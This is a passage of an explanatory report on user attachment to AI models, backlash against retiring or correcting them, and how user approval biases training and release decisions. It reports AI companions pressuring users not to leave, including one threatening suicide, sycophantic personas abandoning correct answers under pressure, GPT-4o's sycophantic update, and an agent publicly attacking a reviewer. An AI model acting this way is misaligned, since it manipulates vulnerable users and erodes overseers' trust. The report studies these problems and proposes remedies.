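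Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, with up to two reasons counted per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
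| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Most posts that gave a reason did not mention trust or a relationship. But "style" could mean warmth or good prose, so these categories don't distinguish users who were fond of the model from users who found it useful. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. Severe attachment was rare in the Claude conversations described earlier, but a small group can still run a highly visible campaign.

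Some users objected mainly to having no say. In Lai's sample, 52% of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts that described the loss of choice more mildly or not at all. Expressions of grief were no more common in the forceful posts. The group is small, and people who write "forced" are probably more inclined to write about rights anyway. But if the pattern is real, a developer could reduce some of the resistance by changing how it withdraws a model, even if users remain just as attached.

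### Grief after companion updates

People also grieve when a chatbot stays in service but its personality changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after two updates, the launch of GPT-5 and Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. The Replika update is closer to a safety correction than the GPT-5 launch, because it came after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors.

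Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Posts expressing loss also increased, and users described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else", which goes beyond the anger any unpopular update would cause. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health. De Freitas points out that these are signs in people's language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users aren't typical.

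The updates also changed what the products could do, so the study can't fully separate a lost relationship from a lost feature. The figures also don't show whether the same people posted before and after. *After the lights go out*, a study of an AI agent's shutdown, has a stronger design here because it follows the same accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo. Such data lets researchers check whether the people who objected later had expressed attachment beforehand.

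### Attachment that users bring and attachment that products cultivate

Some users would probably become attached to almost any assistant. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their perceptions of their own companion strongly predicted their perceptions of the new chatbot, and by the third week the two had begun to converge. If attachment carries over as well, resistance to a replacement may fade within weeks. But the new chatbot didn't replace anyone's companion, and the user who missed Rui might have judged it more harshly if it had.

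Products can also cultivate attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) suggest that models trained to win approval in brief conversations may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection. Some AI companions pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. In the experiment described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received a reply. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that all six manipulative tactics, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people chatting longer than in the control conditions. Five of the six companies studied used such tactics. Some participants felt guilty, but others felt angry or creeped out, so staying longer isn't proof of affection.

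For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews don't establish how common this behavior is.

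These studies cover users leaving a companion rather than companies withdrawing one. Still, users have more reason to see a companion's retirement as cruel if it has sent them messages begging them to stay. A developer can stop its product from sending such messages but can do little about the loneliness or hopes that users bring with them. To measure how much the product contributes to users' reactions, the developer could randomly give new users a version designed to encourage closeness or one that isn't, then compare how they react to the same update months later.

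### Whether this is really attachment

Sceptics can accept that users are upset but doubt that they are attached in the psychological sense. In Hwang and colleagues' summary of attachment theory, people form attachments to partners they see as safe and reliable. They distinguish this from withdrawal, the unpleasant feelings when an activity stops. A user who writes "I lost my friend" could be expressing either, or complaining vividly about a product. Lai acknowledges that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

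Attachment is also different from harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI. It found behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the companion, in 63.2% of conversations, and observable harm to the user or their relationships in 10.5%. It treats attachment as distinct from both and not a problem in itself.

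A developer can judge whether attachment hinders a correction without settling what attachment is, but it needs to know whether users object for reasons unrelated to how well the new model works. Campaigners called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims by measuring the models and found that empathy wasn't the difference. But equal empathy scores don't show that a novelist using the new model gets drafts as good as before.

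### Telling attachment from sound objections

One test is whether objections track a measured loss of performance. Before announcing a change, the developer asks a sample of users how attached they are to the assistant, since people who have already joined a protest may describe themselves differently. With their permission, it then runs their past tasks on both models, and judges who don't know which model wrote which answer compare the results. Suppose these shares of users object to the change:

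| | Their tasks got worse | Their tasks did not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly attached users | 40% | 10% |
| Strongly attached users | 55% | 40% |

In this invented example, strongly attached users object much more often, even when they have lost nothing measurable. Their objections are also less informative, because a real loss raises the share who object by only 15 percentage points, compared with 30 among weakly attached users. The developer still shouldn't dismiss their objections, because more than half of the strongly attached users whose tasks got worse are complaining about a real fault.

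Another test is to give the corrected model the old model's manner. The developer randomly assigns users to the old model, the corrected model with the old manner, or the corrected model with a new manner, and tells all of them that their assistant may have changed. If 5%, 10% and 30% object, the correction accounts for about 5 points and the new manner for another 20. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take about 290 users per group.

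People may object to the new manner for reasons other than attachment, as when a writer needs the old voice for work. The developer can check for this by comparing weakly and strongly attached users within each group. After a few weeks, it can also tell the users whose corrected model kept the old manner that they have been using a replacement. If they object only then, they are objecting to the replacement itself or to having had no say in it. Letting a random half of users choose when to switch would help separate those two reasons.

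Sometimes the manner users are attached to is itself the fault being corrected. A developer correcting sycophancy can keep the jokes and friendly greetings, but not the habit of agreeing with everything. It should test each version with false claims and count how often the model endorses them, to check that the friendly manner hasn't brought the sycophancy back. Users may also bring it back themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who respond to disruptive updates by giving the model instructions about how to behave, or by moving their companion to another company's platform, where the original developer can no longer correct it.

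None of these tests can detect corrections that a developer never attempts because it expects a backlash. To find them, an auditor would have to compare when staff recommended changes with when the company made them, and ask about the gaps.

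## Keeping biased feedback out of training and release decisions

Users' fondness for an assistant can affect the next model long before anyone tries to retire the old one, because developers use people's approval both to train models and to choose which version to release.

### How kindness gets into a model

One common training method is *preference learning*. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a separate *preference model* to score answers. The assistant then answers many practice requests, and training makes it more likely to write answers that score highly.

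The usual formula for predicting choices from scores is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. The further A is ahead, the closer its share gets to 100%.

Suppose two versions of an assistant each make a table of deadlines from the same notes. Version A gets every date right and has a plain manner, while version B gets one date wrong but adds a friendly message. Based on the quality of the work alone, B's score is 0.4 lower than A's, so B should win 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or 40%, of comparisons. But users add 0.6 to B's score for its warmth, which puts it ahead by 0.2, and it wins 55%.

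The preference model learns only from the choices, so it scores answers like B's 0.2 higher. More data won't correct this and will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. B has about an 82% chance of winning the majority of 100 comparisons and is almost certain to win the majority of 1,000.

The preference model will also tend to score warm answers higher on requests that no user rated. Some users' lenient ratings will therefore make the trained assistant warm towards everyone, including people who would never have rated it leniently.

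Kindness reverses the ranking only if it outweighs the real difference in quality. If users had added 0.3 instead of 0.6, A would still have come out ahead, winning about 52% of comparisons. So the risk of a reversal is greatest when two versions are close in quality, as candidates for release often are.

Rewarding warmth doesn't have to make a model less accurate. An answer with A's dates and B's manner would beat both, and training will favour such answers if the model can produce them. Problems arise when warmth and accuracy conflict, for instance when a user is wrong and wants the assistant to agree, or when the developer has to release either A or B as it stands.

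Users' choices are also only one influence on a model. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers now often also train models on synthetic data based on a written specification or constitution.

### An accurate assistant that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people approve of the assistants that hold up best under pressure. They made four personas from GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The "objective" persona was told to be respectful, put accuracy before agreement, and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A "soft-sycophantic" persona was supportive and criticised gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" one put agreement ahead of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions.

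The four personas all answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. The two user studies, with separate groups of people, then measured what people thought of the personas and whether the personas helped them write.

| Persona | Accuracy after pressure | Average improvement in writing (0–5 scale) |
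|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

In the opinion study, 200 people each discussed three topics (social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one randomly assigned persona. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 compared with 4.26).

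In the writing study, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from their persona at least twice and then revised their drafts. A different model graded the drafts with no information about which persona had helped or whether a draft was the first or the last. The quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between personas.

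A company that chose between these versions by satisfaction ratings would prefer the baseline to the objective persona. The ratings also wouldn't reveal the problem with the hard-sycophantic version, which abandoned far more correct answers under pressure than the baseline, though people did not rate the two significantly differently. The second result may be more worrying for a developer, because it means a model could get much worse without its ratings falling.

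However, the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark, while the ratings come from conversations about policies on which reasonable people disagree. The objective persona differed from the others in how much it agreed with people and in how it spoke to them, so either difference could have lowered its ratings. People's confidence in their own opinion also fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. This may have been good for them but unpleasant.

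The writing result is also only weakly reassuring. After adjustment for the first drafts, the objective group's emails scored 0.03 points higher than the baseline group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.18 higher. Feedback improved the emails by 0.30 points on average, so the study could have missed a difference more than half the size of that improvement. A complaint about headphones is also easy to write, so bad advice may not make it much worse.

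### Approval before and after users act

Real users also tend to upvote answers that may not be good for them. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 Claude.ai interactions that users had voted on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up votes was above the overall average for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and also for those that could distort their value judgements or their actions.

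Users approved much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average, presumably because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

The comparison is between different conversations, not repeat votes by the same users, so it doesn't show that people change their votes once they see the consequences. It is also partly circular, because the researchers often recognised that a user had acted on distorted guidance when the user expressed regret, and a user expressing regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

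The same paper tested whether a preference model rewards such answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited an assistant to overstep, for example by making a moral judgement on the user's behalf, and kept the 360 that most often led a model to do so. They generated 32 answers to each and had a preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets of them. The share of distorting answers among its picks barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them. Anthropic had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result is some evidence that a developer can keep users' preference for such answers from dominating the model's choices, though the model didn't make those answers less common.

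### How OpenAI's safeguards failed

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how user approval can outweigh other considerations in both training and release decisions. OpenAI says that several changes, including an extra reward for thumbs-up votes, had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Stored memories about users may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

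The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. Those are sensible changes, since a test for sycophancy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the assistant. The company also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The trial could make the bias worse, because volunteers may be unusually fond of the product. They could help find faults, but a developer shouldn't treat their approval as typical.

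### Liking flattery and sparing the assistant

Most of this evidence concerns people who like agreeable answers, not people who want to spare an assistant's feelings, which is the motive that produces politeness bias. People who want to be kind to the assistant will be franker when it can't see their ratings, but people who enjoy hearing that they are right will rate flattering answers highly on any form.

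Participants in the Duke opinion study answered a survey after each conversation and had little reason to think the assistant would see it, so they were probably reporting their honest feelings. The votes on Claude and GPT-4o could reflect either motive.

The two motives need different remedies. In the example with the wrong date, B will lose its lead if the developer removes more than 0.2 of the 0.6 that users add for warmth. If 0.4 of that 0.6 is politeness, collecting ratings where the assistant can't see them will cut B's share from 55% to 45%, and A will win. If only 0.1 is politeness, B will still win with about 52% after the same change.

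Some of the 0.6 may reflect a real difference, because a friendly assistant can be more pleasant to use, and a developer may reasonably want to know that. The developer can ask users separately whether the answer was pleasant and whether it was correct, although people who like an assistant may well give it high marks for both.

### Seven remedies

No single remedy covers every way that fear or affection can distort feedback. Some also have better evidence behind them than others.

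| Remedy | What it could correct | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ratings outside the chat | Politeness towards the assistant | Mixed results with older machines |
| Have strangers grade unlabelled outputs | Politeness, attachment and some flattery | Plausible |
| Ask again once the outcome is known | Approval that fades when advice goes wrong | Indirect support |
| Audit random sessions | Silence, and differences in who votes | Plausible, with a clear statistical basis |
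| Use a neutral voice at review points | Acceptance due to warmth | Related experiments, with mixed results |
| Require a judgement before the AI's answer | Deference | Researchers have tested related procedures |
| Protect people who report | Fear of consequences | Plausible, with support from hospital staff |

The developer can ask for ratings outside the chat, on a separate page, in its own name or a third party's, and truthfully promise that the assistant will not see them. Experiments on politeness to computers and robots have had mixed results on whether this changes ratings, so a developer should test it on its own product first.

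The main drawback is that fewer people will respond. Users rarely vote even when the button is right under the answer, and those who follow a link to another page may not be typical. The developer can reduce this problem by inviting a small random sample of users and paying them for their time. About 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that B wins 45% of the time instead of 50%.

Graders who have never talked to the assistant have no relationship with it to protect. The developer should give them the request, any source documents and the output, but not the version's name or the user's reaction, and should remove greetings and apologies that aren't part of the work. Graders can then check a table of deadlines against the notes without knowing that the assistant presented it cheerfully. Any praise for the user's question that remains in the output should also have less effect on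 a grader who didn't ask it.

Naveed and Fain paid their participants about $20 an hour. At that rate, 780 ten-minute comparisons would cost $2,600, but lawyers or doctors would cost far more. Strangers also don't know what the user needed, so they might mark down a short answer that suited someone in a hurry. And users must agree to let other people read their conversations, which those with the most sensitive problems may refuse.

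A model grader is cheaper and works at larger scale, but hiding labels is just as important. In 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, the baseline persona in the Duke study gave a piece of work more positive feedback when the user said they really liked it. A model grader that sees a user's delighted thanks might be just as generous to another assistant's work.

The developer can ask users for a second rating once they have had time to find out how the work turned out. A user may rate a table of deadlines highly on Monday and poorly on Friday, after missing one. The drop in approval among Claude users who regretted acting on its guidance gives some indirect support for asking for a second rating.

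To test the idea properly, a developer should ask a random half of users for a rating both immediately and later, and the other half only later. People who have already given a thumbs-up may want to stay consistent, and comparing the two groups' later ratings would show whether this affects their answers.

Waiting for later ratings slows down releases. Users whose work went wrong may have left by the time the developer asks, which would raise approval just as skipped ratings do. Later ratings also won't help when users never discover the mistake, as the users who kept approving of false beliefs suggest.

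Auditing a random sample of sessions gives silent users the same chance of being included as those who vote or complain. Anthropic says its user votes probably over-represent conversations that were especially good or bad.

Relying on votes can also create false trends. Potentially distorting conversations made up a growing share of the Claude votes over the year, but Anthropic can't tell whether they became more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 votes concern distorting conversations and 600 concern basic failures, such as broken code. If a better model reduces the votes about basic failures to 200, the distorting share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though these conversations are no more common. A random sample of all sessions avoids this problem.

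Audits take a lot of time when the fault is rare. About 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have only a 54% chance of seeing one. A model therefore has to screen the conversations first. Audits also raise privacy concerns. Anthropic studied trends in conversations that users had voted on because it keeps these longer than ordinary ones, and users who vote share the conversation with the company. Auditing other users' conversations requires a clear policy on who may read what.

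An assistant could be warm during a conversation but use a neutral voice when it asks someone to check or approve its work. For example, it would write "Two dates do not appear in the notes. Check them before you approve the table." instead of "All done, I really hope you love it!"

Experiments on warm and polite assistants have produced conflicting results about how manner affects what people accept. None tested an assistant that changes its voice only during review, so the remedy is plausible but unproven.

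A plain voice could annoy people. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) had 158 people imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating a burger and fries, and tell a chatbot. Direct replies ("You should not eat...") made people feel the chatbot was threatening their freedom, and people were less willing to follow the advice than when the replies were polite. But the polite chatbot bored some of them.

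Those direct replies were orders about how to live, which is quite different from a neutral request to check a date. The experiment is a good reason to avoid a bossy voice at review points, but only a weak reason to use a warm one. The developer could also have the interface display the request, so that users don't feel they are answering the assistant.

A user who writes down an answer before seeing the assistant's can compare the two. This should help against deference in particular, because the user can't adopt the assistant's view without noticing any disagreement.

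The closest evidence comes from the large analysis of judgements about skin lesions, deepfakes and other cases. In that analysis, having a person and the AI judge separately improved decisions overall but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. It didn't compare people who had already formed a view with people who hadn't, so we still don't know whether judging first would make a chatbot's users better at finding its errors.

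An employee who has to make the whole table first saves no time by using the assistant. A compromise is to find a few dates in the notes before opening the assistant's table. If 2 of 20 dates are wrong, checking 5 at random has a 45% chance of catching at least one. That chance is too low for a single important contract, but over dozens of tables these checks will give an employer a fair idea of how often the assistant gets dates wrong.

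**Protecting people who report.** People who fear an assistant or their employer need a reporting channel that the assistant or their manager can't read. The trainee anaesthetists who overwhelmingly wanted a confidential system for reporting incidents show that there is demand for such protection, but not how many more reports it would produce.

Reviewers need different protections against different threats. An agent that can publish posts could attack a reviewer by name, as happened to the matplotlib maintainer, so a project might let reviewers use a shared account to reject an agent's code. Employers can promise not to punish staff who report that they approved bad work.

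Anonymity makes reports harder to investigate because nobody can ask the reporter for missing details. A small team that knows who reported what but keeps the names from everyone else can solve much of this problem, if people trust the team. Protecting reporters is useless if their reports have no effect. OpenAI's expert testers voiced their doubts about GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it.

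### Does it help to make people aware?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The law calls this tendency automation bias.

The rule does not apply yet. Under the amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, it starts on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary office assistant that makes tables of deadlines would probably not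 be high-risk, so the rule wouldn't cover most situations in which users grow fond of a chatbot.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness alone is enough to counter automation bias. Their paper is a legal analysis, not an experiment, but its reasoning fits what psychologists know about the bias. People over-rely on machines partly because they are tired, have too much work or face a badly designed screen, and knowing about the bias doesn't give an overworked reviewer more time to check a document. The provider controls the screen and the organisation using the system controls the workload, but the Act doesn't explicitly require that organisation to address automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a sensible reading of the Act would still require it to.

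They also see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice. General warnings have worked less well than descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail, so providers that add a notice should make it specific.

Too much suspicion is also harmful. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overseers could start rejecting good outputs, and that the law may even encourage this by naming only the bias towards trusting machines. A reviewer who wanted to seem independent could then turn down a person whom an AI system had correctly judged eligible.

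Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. One bad approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was over-relying on the system, and people may not agree on the right answer to questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' training or use time stamps to see whether reviewers were approving outputs too quickly to have read them.

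The rule also doesn't cover affection or fear. A reviewer can know about automation bias, notice a wrong date and still let it pass to avoid an argument with a touchy assistant. Awareness may be especially weak against politeness, because participants in the 1990s experiments were polite to computers even though they were sure they never would be.

The same article sets a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule changes what reviewers must do rather than what they know, and an inspector can check whether they did it.

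An employer can test awareness training by randomly choosing which reviewers receive it first and planting the same errors in the work both groups review. It can then compare how many errors each group reports and how much sound work each rejects.
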